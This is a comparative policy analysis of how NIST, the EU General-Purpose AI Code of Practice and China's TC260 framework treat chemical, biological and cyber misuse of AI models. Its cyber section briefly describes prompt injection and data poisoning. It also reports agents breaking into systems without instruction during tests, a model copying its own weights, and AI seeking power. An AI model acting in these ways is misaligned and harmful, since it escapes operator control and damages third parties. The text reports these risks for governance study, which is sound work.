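# Chemical, biological and cyber misuse provisions in NIST, EU and Chinese AI guidance

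## The documents compared and how they came about

Chemical, biological and cyber misuse provisions in official AI guidance address the deliberate use of AI models to build weapons or attack computer systems. Authorities in the United States, the European Union and China have issued such guidance since 2024. The main American texts are two publications of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. The EU text is the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Chinese text is the AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024, with a second version in 2025.

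All three governments name much the same danger, but a developer can learn little from that about what it has to do. A company that offers one capable model in all three places might find that a single set of precautions satisfies every authority. It might also find that the documents share mostly vocabulary, and that one authority requires what another only suggests. The purpose of this comparison is to determine whether the governments require comparable safeguards or only use similar wording.

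### Basic terms

A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and modify the model, so the risk of misuse depends heavily on whether the developer publishes them, keeps them secure or loses them to theft.

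CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and describes weapons and materials. Misuse means deliberately using a model to cause harm. The term excludes accidents and harmful actions that a model takes without instruction.

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) limits its guidance to marginal risk, meaning the additional or novel risk that a model introduces. If a chatbot explains how a toxin works and a library textbook explains it equally well, the chatbot adds almost no risk, however dangerous the toxin is. The same model can therefore look alarming or harmless depending on which tools and knowledge one assumes the attacker already has.

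### The United States: an executive order and two texts

Both American texts go back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. He directed the Secretary of Commerce, through NIST, to write a generative AI companion to the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, a general voluntary guide from January 2023. He also asked for guidelines to help developers, especially those of "dual-use foundation models", run red-teaming tests, in which testers play the attacker and try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. The order defined these models as having at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) and performing well, or being easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples include helping non-experts make CBRN weapons and automating cyberattacks.

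NIST published the final version of the companion and the first draft of the misuse guidelines on 26 July 2024, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024).

NIST's companion document, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), is known as the GenAI Profile. It is meant for any organisation that designs, develops, uses or evaluates generative AI. NIST staff and guest researchers wrote it with help from a public working group. It describes twelve risks, including false output, privacy, copyright and environmental cost. Only two, "CBRN Information or Capabilities" and "Information Security", directly concern weapons and attacks. Two choices of scope limit what the document offers on these two risks. The working group concentrated on governance, content provenance, testing before deployment and incident disclosure, so NIST's suggested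 actions mostly concern those matters. NIST also included only risks that had an empirical evidence base in mid-2024, leaving out speculative ones that more advanced systems might bring.

The misuse guidelines are narrower and much more detailed. The US AI Safety Institute, which NIST set up to carry on the work of the executive order, wrote them. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), and the institute released a second draft on 15 January 2025. According to NIST's notice of that release, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft added two long appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse, and another on methods of measurement. It also placed more emphasis on marginal risk and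 adapted the advice for developers who publish their models' weights.

The second draft is the relevant one for comparison. In it, NIST sets out seven objectives: identify potential misuse risk, plan for it, protect the model from unauthorised access, measure the risk, mitigate it before deployment, monitor and respond to misuse, and disclose how these measures work. The advice is mainly for initial developers, because they know most about a model and can act earliest. There are shorter lists of suggestions for others, including cloud companies, hosting platforms, app stores and outside evaluators. All of the advice is voluntary, and organisations may meet the objectives in whatever way they "deem appropriate and proportionate" to the risks of their models.

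### What became of the misuse draft

Five days after NIST released the second draft, President Trump took office and revoked Executive Order 14110. The revocation did not cancel either text. The GenAI Profile was already final and had always been voluntary. NIST's publication catalogue still listed the Profile as Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024), *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, when the agency updated the record in April 2026.

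The misuse draft was in a weaker position because the executive order behind it had been revoked and its comment period ran until 15 March 2025. NIST still had grounds to finish the draft, because it had also cited a presidential memorandum of October 2024 and the National AI Initiative Act, which, as an act of Congress, a president cannot revoke.

NIST seems never to have finished AI 800-1, its draft guidance on misuse. As of December 2025, Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in a database that tracks technology regulation, listed nothing after the close of comments. NIST's own list of AI news from 2026 includes two later numbers in the same series, AI 800-3 on the statistics of model evaluation and AI 800-4 on monitoring after deployment, but no final AI 800-1. However, in August 2025 Werner (2024)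 added a note to *NIST Releases New Framework to Address Risks of Generative AI*, an article for the auditing firm BABL AI, saying that NIST had finalised AI 800-1 in the middle of that year. The note is probably mistaken, because it gives the supposed final version a title that neither draft has and conflicts with the database's record from four months later. Most likely, the second draft has stood since March 2025, neither finished nor withdrawn.

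It is less clear whether NIST is now replacing the misuse draft piece by piece. Since early 2026 the agency has asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft about one kind of test. On 24 November 2026 it also opened a consultation on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments due by 22 February. Uplift is how much more a person can accomplish with a model than with other tools, and measuring it is central to the misuse draft. Judging by their titles, both newer drafts concern evaluation, which is one of the seven objectives, and would leave the advice on safeguards, monitoring and disclosure unchanged.

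The "SI" in the November title comes from the institute's second change of name. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the heading of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". In 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that the institute's partner body, the AI Safety Consortium, had also dropped "Safety" from its name. The consortium had about 280 member organisations at its height, and one of its six new task groups was still to work on chemical and biological security. By October 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the government news site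 ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". In current American documents, SI therefore means AI, not a more powerful class of system.

The weapons work continued after both changes. On its page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST tasks the centre with evaluating commercial models under voluntary agreements, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its mandate also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The American body best placed to align its guidance with the EU's is therefore also instructed to resist European rules it considers excessive.

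### The European Union: a voluntary route through a binding law

The EU began with a binding regulation, the AI Act, which places special duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Providers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act states these duties in general terms, and the Code sets out a specific procedure for meeting them. A provider that signs the Code commits to that procedure and can cite it as its way of complying. A provider that does not sign has the same duties and must show by some other means that it meets them.

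The European Commission appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write its *Safety & Security Chapter*. They worked for nine months through several rounds of drafting, with comments from AI companies, civil society and other specialists, and the Commission published the result in July 2025. The chapter requires each signatory to write its own "Safety and Security Framework" (unrelated to the Chinese Framework), which describes how it will manage risk. Before putting a model on the market, the signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It reports its work to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models.

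In a statement on the day of publication, the chairs wrote that they had drafted the chapter on the assumption that it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, and named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models they had in mind. They warned that, by some estimates, hundreds of models would pass the computing threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold and to review the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years.

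NIST's GenAI Profile set speculative future risks aside. By contrast, signatories of the European Commission's later chapter accept the precautionary principle for risks that the data do not yet allow them to assess fully, and they agree to take account of where research and development are heading.

### China: a technical committee under the internet regulator

The Chinese text comes from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which draws up the country's cybersecurity standards. TC260 works closely with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator of the internet and of public AI services. The newsletter Geopolitechs translated the CAC's announcement of the second version in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. According to the announcement, the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, organised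 AI institutions, research institutes and companies to draft that version under the CAC's guidance. It then came out as a TC260 "technical document", which ranks below both a regulation and a formal national standard.

According to Geopolitechs, this arrangement is strategic: the CAC has already issued binding rules on generative AI, has not rushed to add more, and keeps its influence through a committee document that it can revise every year. This is one commentator's interpretation, but the release dates are consistent with it. Version 1.0 appeared on 9 September 2024 and Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025, both during the annual national cybersecurity week.

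Version 1.0 was closer to a statement of principles, though it already covered the possibility that AI could help malicious actors obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, explains that the second version kept the structure and added detail. Framework 2.0 introduced five risk levels, from low to "extremely serious", based on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. It also organises the safety advice by stage, from research and development through deployment and operation to use, instead of by who should follow it, as version 1.0 did.

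The two accounts disagree about which categories of risk were in version 1.0. Geopolitechs lists three: risks inherent in the technology, risks from its application, and derivative risks such as job losses. According to SESEC, version 1.0 had only the first two, and the third is new. SESEC is right about the headings, but the older text already included several of the social harms now listed under the third. The disagreement does not affect the provisions on weapons.

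### The texts side by side

| Text | Issuer | Date | Addressee | Legal status | Weapons-related risks named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI Profile | NIST | July 2024 | Organisations that build or use generative AI | Voluntary, final | CBRN; offensive cyber operations |
| NIST misuse draft | NIST | January 2025 | Mainly initial developers of dual-use foundation models | Voluntary, unfinished | CBRN; offensive cyber operations |
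| The Code | European Commission | July 2025 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Voluntary compliance route | CBRN; cyber offence |
| Framework 2.0 | TC260, under CAC guidance | September 2025 | Developers, operators and users of AI | Non-binding | Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons; cyberattacks |

"Voluntary" covers quite different situations in that table. A developer can ignore the misuse draft without breaking any rule, but one that ignores the Code must still comply with the AI Act. China's case lies between these two. Framework 2.0 is not binding, but public AI services in China must comply with separate binding rules, so anyone who reads only the Framework would underestimate what the authorities can demand.

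## Chemical and biological weapons: access to information or added capability

All four texts list chemical and biological weapons among the risks of AI, but they use two different ideas of what makes a model dangerous. The first concerns information, and on this view a model is dangerous if it contains, or will reveal, sensitive knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The second concerns capability, meaning whether the model lets a person do something they could not otherwise do. NIST now wants to learn to measure this gain, known as uplift.

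Tests based on access to information and on added capability often lead to the same conclusion. A model that gave a novice a complete and previously secret plan would be dangerous by either test. The two tests lead to different conclusions in less extreme cases.

A model that recites textbook facts about the bacterium that causes anthrax is giving information about a known biological weapon, but the marginal risk is close to zero. This output is a problem if the test is access to information, and the natural remedy is to filter out the subject, but it hardly matters if the test is added capability.

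A novice might describe a failed experiment to a model, which then suggests what went wrong. Each answer may be ordinary laboratory advice that mentions no weapon, so a search for sensitive facts would miss it. This help is close to the central worry on the capability view, because the novice lacked practical skill.

Biological design tools are harder to classify. These specialised models work on biological sequences and structures instead of ordinary text, and they can propose molecules that do not exist in nature. A tool may contain no sensitive documents, and a list of forbidden knowledge cannot include a molecule that does not yet exist. Someone who judges by capability would take the tool seriously but would also ask who is using it, because an expert might attempt things that nobody could do before, while a novice might not manage to operate it.

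### How each text words the risk

While writing the GenAI Profile, NIST shifted its description of the risk from access to information towards added capability. The April 2024 draft called the risk "CBRN Information" and described it as lower barriers to entry or easier access to harmful information. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* (2024) criticised this wording as both too broad and too narrow. It was too broad because it covered general facts about a known pathogen, and because "dangerous biological materials" could mean a reagent that gives one person a severe allergic reaction or a virus that starts a pandemic. It was too narrow because it left out models that tutor novices through real laboratory work, design tools, and robotic laboratories that make pathogens autonomously. The center proposed "CBRN Capabilities" instead, meaning capabilities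 that could enable society-wide harm.

In the final version, published in July 2024, NIST renamed the risk "CBRN Information or Capabilities". It now covers "eased access to or synthesis of materially nefarious information or design capabilities" related to such weapons. "Synthesis" here probably means combining information, not making a chemical. The change, which the comment may or may not have prompted, only partly addressed the Johns Hopkins group's concern. The definition still lists information first and adds only design capabilities. It omits hands-on help in a laboratory, which the group had stressed.

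NIST also thought the danger was mostly in the future. It cited studies in which language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered. It added that anyone making or using a biological agent would still need expertise, materials and infrastructure. NIST limited the studies' finding to the best models at the time, all of which predate July 2024, so it does not describe the models available in late 2026.

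The European wording is about capability almost throughout. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which contains the Safety and Security chapter, defines the risk as enabling CBRN attacks or accidents. This includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the impact they can achieve, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it. A model that tutors people well in laboratory work increases the number who could carry out an attack, whereas a design tool may let people who are already capable of an attack do more damage.

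A signatory whose model only repeats public facts would therefore have good grounds for saying that the model does not significantly lower barriers. It would still have to consider the question, because CBRN is one of four risks that signatories must identify regardless of their own analysis, and they must then write scenarios of how the harm could occur. The definition gives no figure for "significantly". In cases of doubt, signatories agree to interpret it in good faith, based on the probability and severity of the harm. Samwald and colleagues also encourage precise safeguards that reduce biological risk without unduly limiting a model's usefulness in medicine. That aim makes sense only if the danger comes from particular abilities rather than from biology as a subject.

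China's Framework 2.0 mentions both knowledge and capability but focuses more on knowledge. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis by Sheehan and Singer (2025), quotes the official English text, in which TC260 describes the risk involving nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities". According to China Daily (2025), TC260 attributes this risk to developers often training models on broad collections of data, which may include basic knowledge about such weapons. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that training a modern model inevitably takes in knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses.

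TC260 adds that "extremist groups and terrorists may be able to acquire relevant knowledge" through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and passes relevant excerpts to the model, which bases its answer on them. The model can then answer questions about material that was not in its training data. One of TC260's own remedies, keeping sensitive weapons data out of the training set, would therefore not stop a model from using such data in retrieved documents. NIST's misuse draft also mentions retrieval, but as one of the aids that evaluators can give a model when they test what it can do.

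"Loss of control" can mislead readers comparing the texts because it refers to different risks. Samwald and colleagues use it to mean that people will no longer be able to direct, modify or shut down a model, while TC260's sentence about weapons uses it to mean losing control of knowledge. TC260's wording may reflect the concerns of a state that guards such knowledge and worries about where it will end up, but a few translated words are weak evidence for that.

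Chinese specialists consider capability as well as knowledge. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (roughly, "The Misuse of AI by Non-State Actors and Its Impact on International Security"; Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a collection from a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, opens with the claim that advanced AI is profoundly changing how people acquire both technical capability and expertise. It discusses terrorists and transnational criminal groups, and came out of talks with American and European organisations in Munich in February 2026. The difference in official wording may therefore exaggerate the difference in understanding.

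### NIST's analysis of actors and barriers

The misuse draft has the most developed account of capability, in its appendix on chemical and biological risk. NIST suggests that developers begin with people and not with dangerous topics. They write threat profiles, which describe who might misuse a model, for which tasks, in what way and with what harm. States often have teams of scientists, money and specialised facilities, so NIST treats them separately. For everyone else it offers three illustrative profiles:

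- an organised violent group with several members, some funding and possibly access to suitable facilities;
- an individual with advanced scientific training, such as a doctorate in a relevant branch of biology;
- a lone actor or small group with malicious intent but little expertise or money.

For each profile, a developer can consider the actor's laboratory experience, available time, ability to obtain materials and skill with AI models, including getting around safeguards. A model's basic laboratory advice would be little help to someone with a doctorate in the field but could greatly help the lone actor, who may still have nowhere to use it.

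The next step is to identify the barriers each actor faces, which NIST describes as technical, operational and motivational. Technical barriers are the scientific difficulties of making or obtaining an agent and delivering it, including the need for practical know-how that specialists gain from experience. Operational barriers include the need for facilities, equipment, money and staff, and the checks that suppliers run on their customers. A model cannot provide facilities, but it might help someone work out the minimum they need or find a substitute for what they cannot get.

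Motivational barriers are less obvious. A person may never have thought of using such a weapon, may assume it is too difficult, or may fear that investigators would trace the attack. NIST is concerned that a model could make a complicated process look manageable and reduce the need to recruit collaborators. The model would then increase the risk without revealing any sensitive facts, so a definition based on information would not cover it.

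Developers then compare scenarios on three factors. The first is severity, or how much harm a successful attack would do. The second is the counterfactual effect, or the marginal risk the model adds for each kind of actor. An actor with a professional laboratory or a legitimate industrial supplier may already be likely to succeed by some routes, in which case the model adds little. The third is how likely the model is to help someone past a particular barrier. NIST warns against considering barriers one at a time, since an actor who has solved the technical problems but not the operational ones may still be unable to do much.

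NIST also sorts the tasks by how much legitimate use they have. The mildest group has many legitimate uses and some potential for misuse, and includes combining scientific knowledge, for example by reviewing literature or planning experiments. A more serious group covers laboratory assistance, laboratory automation, obtaining or making agents, and designing them on a computer. NIST treats only two kinds of task as predominantly harmful: turning an agent into a weapon and spreading it, and getting around biosecurity controls.

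NIST says developers mainly need detailed profiles when a model might advance what malicious actors can do with chemistry or biology; others can usually compare their model with existing ones. It expects US agencies to supply much of the knowledge about real attackers, which companies lack. Even with that help, NIST concedes, there have been few attacks from which to estimate the existing risk, and it is hard to infer real-world danger from a model's performance on a task.

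### Whether public information can add risk

A developer might extend the idea of marginal risk and argue that public information should not count at all, since a model that refuses to repeat it mostly frustrates students and researchers. NIST accepts much of this argument. The GenAI Profile acknowledges that knowledge about chemical and biological threats is often public. The misuse draft notes that attackers may have other tools that serve them better than a foundation model. It adds that serious harm usually requires a chain of tasks, only some of which a model can help with, and that controls on physical materials may matter much more.

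The reply is that individual facts may be public without being assembled into a usable whole. The relevant knowledge crosses several disciplines, and a novice may not know which pieces matter or how they fit together. A model can gather the pieces and fill some of the gaps. People also learn tacit skills by doing, such as recognising why an experiment keeps failing, and rarely write them down, so a search engine often cannot find them. A model that answers follow-up questions and interprets pictures of the results might supply some of this knowledge.

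In 2024 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argued that these practical barriers were falling. Machines were doing a growing share of laboratory work, researchers could rent some of them remotely, and language models had successfully directed laboratory robots. The finding of "minimal assistance" came from early studies of general chatbots used on their own. The group noted that none of these studies had measured how much a model would help if its developer had deliberately trained it on material such as the virology literature, and none had tested a language model together with a biological design tool.

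Both sides ask what a person can do with the model that they could not do without it, but they disagree about what stops most would-be attackers. A model that patiently explains public facts could be dangerous if the main barrier is know-how, but even one that teaches very well may change little if the barrier is materials, facilities or the will to act. In the GenAI Profile, NIST leaves this open, saying that the effect of AI will depend on what the key barriers are and how well it helps people overcome them. Trials that compare people working with and without a model can settle part of the question, but they cannot show whether an attacker would obtain the materials or want to go ahead.

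The reply seems right that "it is all on the internet" does not show that a model is harmless. But it does not show how large the added risk is, and it does not support a rule based on subject matter, which would block textbook facts about anthrax and let the laboratory advice through. An information rule is, however, cheap and easy to check. A company with no biologists can search its data for a list of topics, whereas judging capability takes experts, who NIST admits are scarce.

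### Weapons and models that the definitions leave out

The four texts also differ in which weapons they name and in how they treat specialised biological models.

| Text | Weapons named | Specialised biological models |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI Profile | CBRN | Design tools named as something to assess |
| NIST misuse draft | CBRN in the introduction; detailed advice on chemical and biological only | Out of scope, except where a general model uses them |
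| The Code | CBRN, and capabilities for "other such" weapons | In scope only if general-purpose and with systemic risk |
| Framework 2.0 | Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile | Sheehan and Singer report concern about biology and genetics, under research ethics |

NIST gives the nuclear and radiological parts of "CBRN" much less attention than the chemical and biological parts. The misuse draft mentions nuclear and radiological weapons in its introduction and in the definition it takes from the executive order, but gives no specific advice on them. The GenAI Profile's definition covers all four kinds of weapon, but its discussion of evidence is about chemistry and biology. The Johns Hopkins group had asked NIST to separate the four, arguing that each calls for different precautions and that design tools for biology were advancing much faster than any for nuclear or radiological weapons.

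Only TC260 names missiles, so the Chinese wording would clearly cover a model that helped someone build one. The European case is arguable, because Samwald and colleagues include "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities" among the possible sources of risk without specifying which weapons they mean. TC260's phrase omits radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Sheehan and Singer's summary of the passage as being about CBRN weapons is therefore convenient but not quite accurate.

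The European definition also covers accidents, whereas NIST's misuse draft excludes accidental harm from its main guidance, though the appendix says that organisations may also consider researchers who cause harm because they lack safety expertise. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a comment on the second draft, asked NIST to give such accidents more prominence. The group expected a significant share of the harm to be unintended, because most people who use these models for biology mean well. For instance, a model might give a researcher instructions for making a supposedly harmless substance that turns out to be toxic.

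The group's more serious objection in the same comment was that NIST lists new or enhanced agents among the threats developers should consider, but leaves out the specialised biological design tools most likely to produce them. The group thought the draft was still "anchored on" language models, despite its long new appendix. It wanted NIST to extend the guidance to the largest biological models and mark which recommendations apply to them.

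NIST had some reason to keep the subjects apart. It says that evaluating a protein design model typically takes different methods from evaluating an assistant, and in October 2024 it had already asked for separate comments on the safety of chemical and biological models. The Johns Hopkins group welcomed that consultation but wanted NIST to build any resulting guidance into the misuse draft. It also argued that large biological models already meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model. This claim is less certain, because the executive order's definition requires a model to be trained on broad data and applicable across a wide range of contexts, and a model trained only on biological sequences might meet neither requirement.

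NIST and the European drafters cover part of the gap, because both consider what a general model can do with other tools. NIST's list of tasks includes guiding a person in the use of specialised biological software and operating it directly. Samwald and colleagues count access to other AI models as a possible source of risk. Combining the two kinds of model matters because, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out, non-experts often find specialised models hard to use, and a general assistant could do the difficult part for them. The Center wanted NIST to call much more clearly for tests of that combination, which the draft mentions only briefly. Even with such tests, the company that makes the assistant would be the one responsible for assessing the risk. A company that makes only the design tool could reasonably conclude that neither the misuse draft nor the Code applies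 to it.

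## Cyber misuse: AI as a tool of attack and AI as a target

"AI cyber risk" can mean that a person uses a model to attack computer systems, that a person attacks a model or the data, software and hardware it depends on, or that a model breaks into a system without being told to. The third kind covers only attacks that nobody ordered. If a criminal tells an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser) to rob a company, that is the first kind, however little the criminal does afterwards.

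The American, European and Chinese texts all cover cybersecurity extensively, but much of that material is about protecting AI systems from hackers. Companies already have reasons to protect their own systems, since they bear much of the loss from a breach, whereas if a developer's model helps someone breach a third party's system, the third party bears the loss. Guidance is therefore needed more for preventing misuse, and a text can discuss cybersecurity at length while including little guidance of that kind.

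### The American texts

NIST's GenAI Profile covers both attacks with AI and attacks on AI under one heading, "Information Security". The definition includes lower barriers to hacking, malware and phishing, partly because models can automate the search for vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers exploit. It also includes the new openings for attack that AI systems create. NIST was less tentative about cyberattacks than about biological weapons, which it treated as a future risk. It cited reports that language models could already find some vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them.

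Even so, NIST devotes more space to attacks on AI. One kind is prompt injection, in which an attacker writes input that makes an AI system behave in ways its operator did not intend. An attacker without direct access to the system can plant the text where the model will later retrieve it. Researchers have used this method to steal private data and run malicious code on other people's machines. Another is data poisoning, or tampering with training data to change how a model behaves.

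The Profile suggests that developers write a test plan before they build highly capable models. The plan should check whether "the model may misuse" CBRN information or offensive cyber capabilities. NIST probably meant misuse by people, although the wording literally describes a model acting without instruction, because one grouping it offers for the twelve risks puts Information Security under "misuse by humans". NIST also suggests minimum thresholds for deciding whether to release a model, and tags that action as relevant to CBRN but not to Information Security.

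The misuse draft has an appendix on cyberattacks that use an AI model. In it, NIST advises developers to group attackers by motive and skill, as cyber defenders already do. The main groups are state-linked hackers, who may want to spy or sabotage, and criminals, who may want a ransom or trade secrets. Others sell hacking tools or access to networks they have breached, and some act out of political conviction. NIST lists states alongside the other attackers here, but for chemical and biological weapons it treated them separately from its three sample profiles.

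NIST then describes three ways a model could increase the harm. The first is automation, which lets attackers carry out more attacks with the same resources. A model could do much of the time-consuming work of gathering public information about a target and adapting malware to it.

Attainment means that an attack is more likely to succeed, often because the attacker can use a better technique. Zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that defenders do not yet know about, sell for high prices on the grey market, and NIST takes this as a sign that many attackers cannot obtain them. Phishing emails written for one person may also work better than mass mailings, but they take longer to write.

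Accessibility means that more people can carry out attacks. A model would have this effect if it reliably coached a beginner through every phase of a break-in. The routes can overlap, since a model that writes good phishing emails both saves an experienced gang time and gives a novice a skill they lacked.

NIST tells developers to find the capabilities that matter by looking for bottlenecks, the steps that currently hold a given attacker back, and by considering the software attackers already use. This applies the idea of marginal risk to hacking, since a model that only matches a free network scanner adds little. NIST also recommends looking at the economics of cybercrime. Some targets are too small to justify an expert's time but would become worth attacking if automation made attacks cheap. A model could therefore cause a lot of damage even if it could only do what skilled hackers already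 can.

NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Cyber AI Profile) applies the agency's general cybersecurity guide to AI. It covers three areas: Secure (protecting AI systems), Defend (using AI for cyber defence) and Thwart (resisting attacks that use AI). NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026 and planned a fuller public draft for later that year.

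The "Thwart" part of the Cyber AI Profile is guidance for potential victims of AI-enabled attacks. According to *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Goodwin Procter, companies should prepare for deepfakes aimed at their staff, fraud that uses generative AI, and agents that exploit vulnerabilities on their own. This advice can help a bank protect itself, but it doesn't require any change from the developer of the attacker's model, so the profile does not replace the unfinished misuse draft.

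NIST has also drafted guidance on securing AI data centres, SP 800-239, and took comments on it until 25 September 2026. The draft addresses attacks on AI, covering access, management, computation and data storage. It is voluntary for private companies, but Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a legal commentary, points out that earlier NIST security publications became requirements in federal contracts and that this one might too. NIST's guidance on misuse has not become a federal contract requirement so far.

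NIST's misuse draft covers only deliberate misuse, so it excludes models that break into systems without being instructed to. NIST took up such intrusions in 2026, the year agents broke into real organisations during tests. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its guide to handling cyber incidents. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and another may cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST also plans a separate document on agents that go beyond their task during training and evaluation.

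That document seems to have come out since. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, NIST and two security agencies have issued ten voluntary practices for cases where agents act without instruction and undermine the operator's rules or safeguards. The practices range from preparation and detection to recovery and reporting. They concern training and evaluation, so they would not directly cover an agent that a customer is already using.

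### The European definition and the AI Act's cybersecurity duty

Samwald and colleagues define cyber offence as the risk of "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". As with CBRN, the risk covers significantly lower barriers or greater impact. Their examples are automated vulnerability discovery, exploit writing, operational use and "attack scaling". NIST's three routes all have rough counterparts here, with lower barriers corresponding to accessibility, greater impact to attainment, and scaling to automation.

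The phrase "large-scale sophisticated" could still cause trouble. If a model let thousands of unskilled criminals send slightly better phishing emails, the total damage might be enormous, but a signatory might argue that the definition excludes this case because no single attack was sophisticated. The definition's references to barriers and scaling make that a weak argument, as does the good-faith rule that Samwald and colleagues set for doubtful cases. Still, they could have avoided the doubt by dropping the word "sophisticated".

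The AI Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, which protects the model from attackers. A separate duty in the same article, to assess and reduce systemic risks, protects everyone else from attackers who use the model.

Samwald and colleagues treat AI as a tool of attack and AI as a target separately in the Code. Cyber offence is one of the four risks that every signatory must identify. A separate commitment covers protecting the model from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft of its weights. This commitment is narrower than NIST's account of attacks on AI because it is not mainly concerned with prompt injection against a customer's system, though signatories do check training data for signs of tampering.

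An uninstructed intrusion fits the European categories less neatly. The definition of CBRN risk covers "attacks or accidents", but the definition of cyber offence mentions only attacks. Such an intrusion fits more naturally under "loss of control", which Samwald and colleagues take to mean loss of control over the model itself. But an agent might break into a server to finish its task and then stop as soon as its operator objects. People could still shut it down, though arguably the operator did not reliably direct it.

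The gap is probably small in practice, because loss of control is also among the four mandatory risks. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists "lawlessness", acting without reasonable regard to legal duties, among the tendencies that signatories consider when they look for risks. Its security commitment also counts the model as a possible insider, so signatories must guard against a model copying its own weights out of storage, for example by running it in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment).

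### The Chinese entries

In version 1.0 of its Framework, TC260 covered attacks that use AI in a single entry, listing vulnerability discovery, password cracking, malicious code, phishing, network scanning and social engineering (tricking people into giving access). It warned that AI lowers the threshold for attacks and makes defence harder. This is close to the American and European accounts. The entry sets no condition about scale or sophistication, so simple phishing clearly counts. Framework 2.0 still includes cyberattacks among the risks.

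TC260 included many more entries on attacks against AI. Version 1.0 covered theft and tampering, poisoned training data, and backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses that someone plants in software and triggers later. It also covered computing infrastructure, where attackers might use up computing power or spread a threat from one part to another. It advised developers to track flaws in the hardware and software they use and patch them promptly.

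In American and European security guidance, a supply-chain risk is usually that someone has tampered with a component. TC260 also included the risk of losing access to components. Version 1.0 warned that other countries could use export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools. A developer that followed this advice might switch to domestic chips, but that would not prevent criminals from using its model.

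TC260 also raised the possibility that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself and seek power. It listed this under ethical risks, separately from cyberattacks.

| Text | A person attacks with a model | A person attacks a model | A model intrudes without instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI Profile | Part of "Information Security" | The larger part of "Information Security" | One ambiguous suggested action |
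| NIST misuse draft | The whole cyber appendix | Mainly where a breach would allow misuse | Out of scope |
| Cyber AI Profile | Advice to potential victims ("Thwart") | "Secure" | Response to errors by an organisation's own AI |
| The Code | Cyber offence, a mandatory risk | A separate commitment, matching a duty in the AI Act | Loss of control, a mandatory risk |
| Chinese Framework | An entry on cyberattacks | Backdoors, computing infrastructure, supply chain and others | Loss of control, under ethics in version 1.0 |

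Only the misuse draft and the Code give developers much advice about attacks that use their models. The draft is unfinished, and the Code covers only the most capable models.

### Why the approach to biology does not carry over

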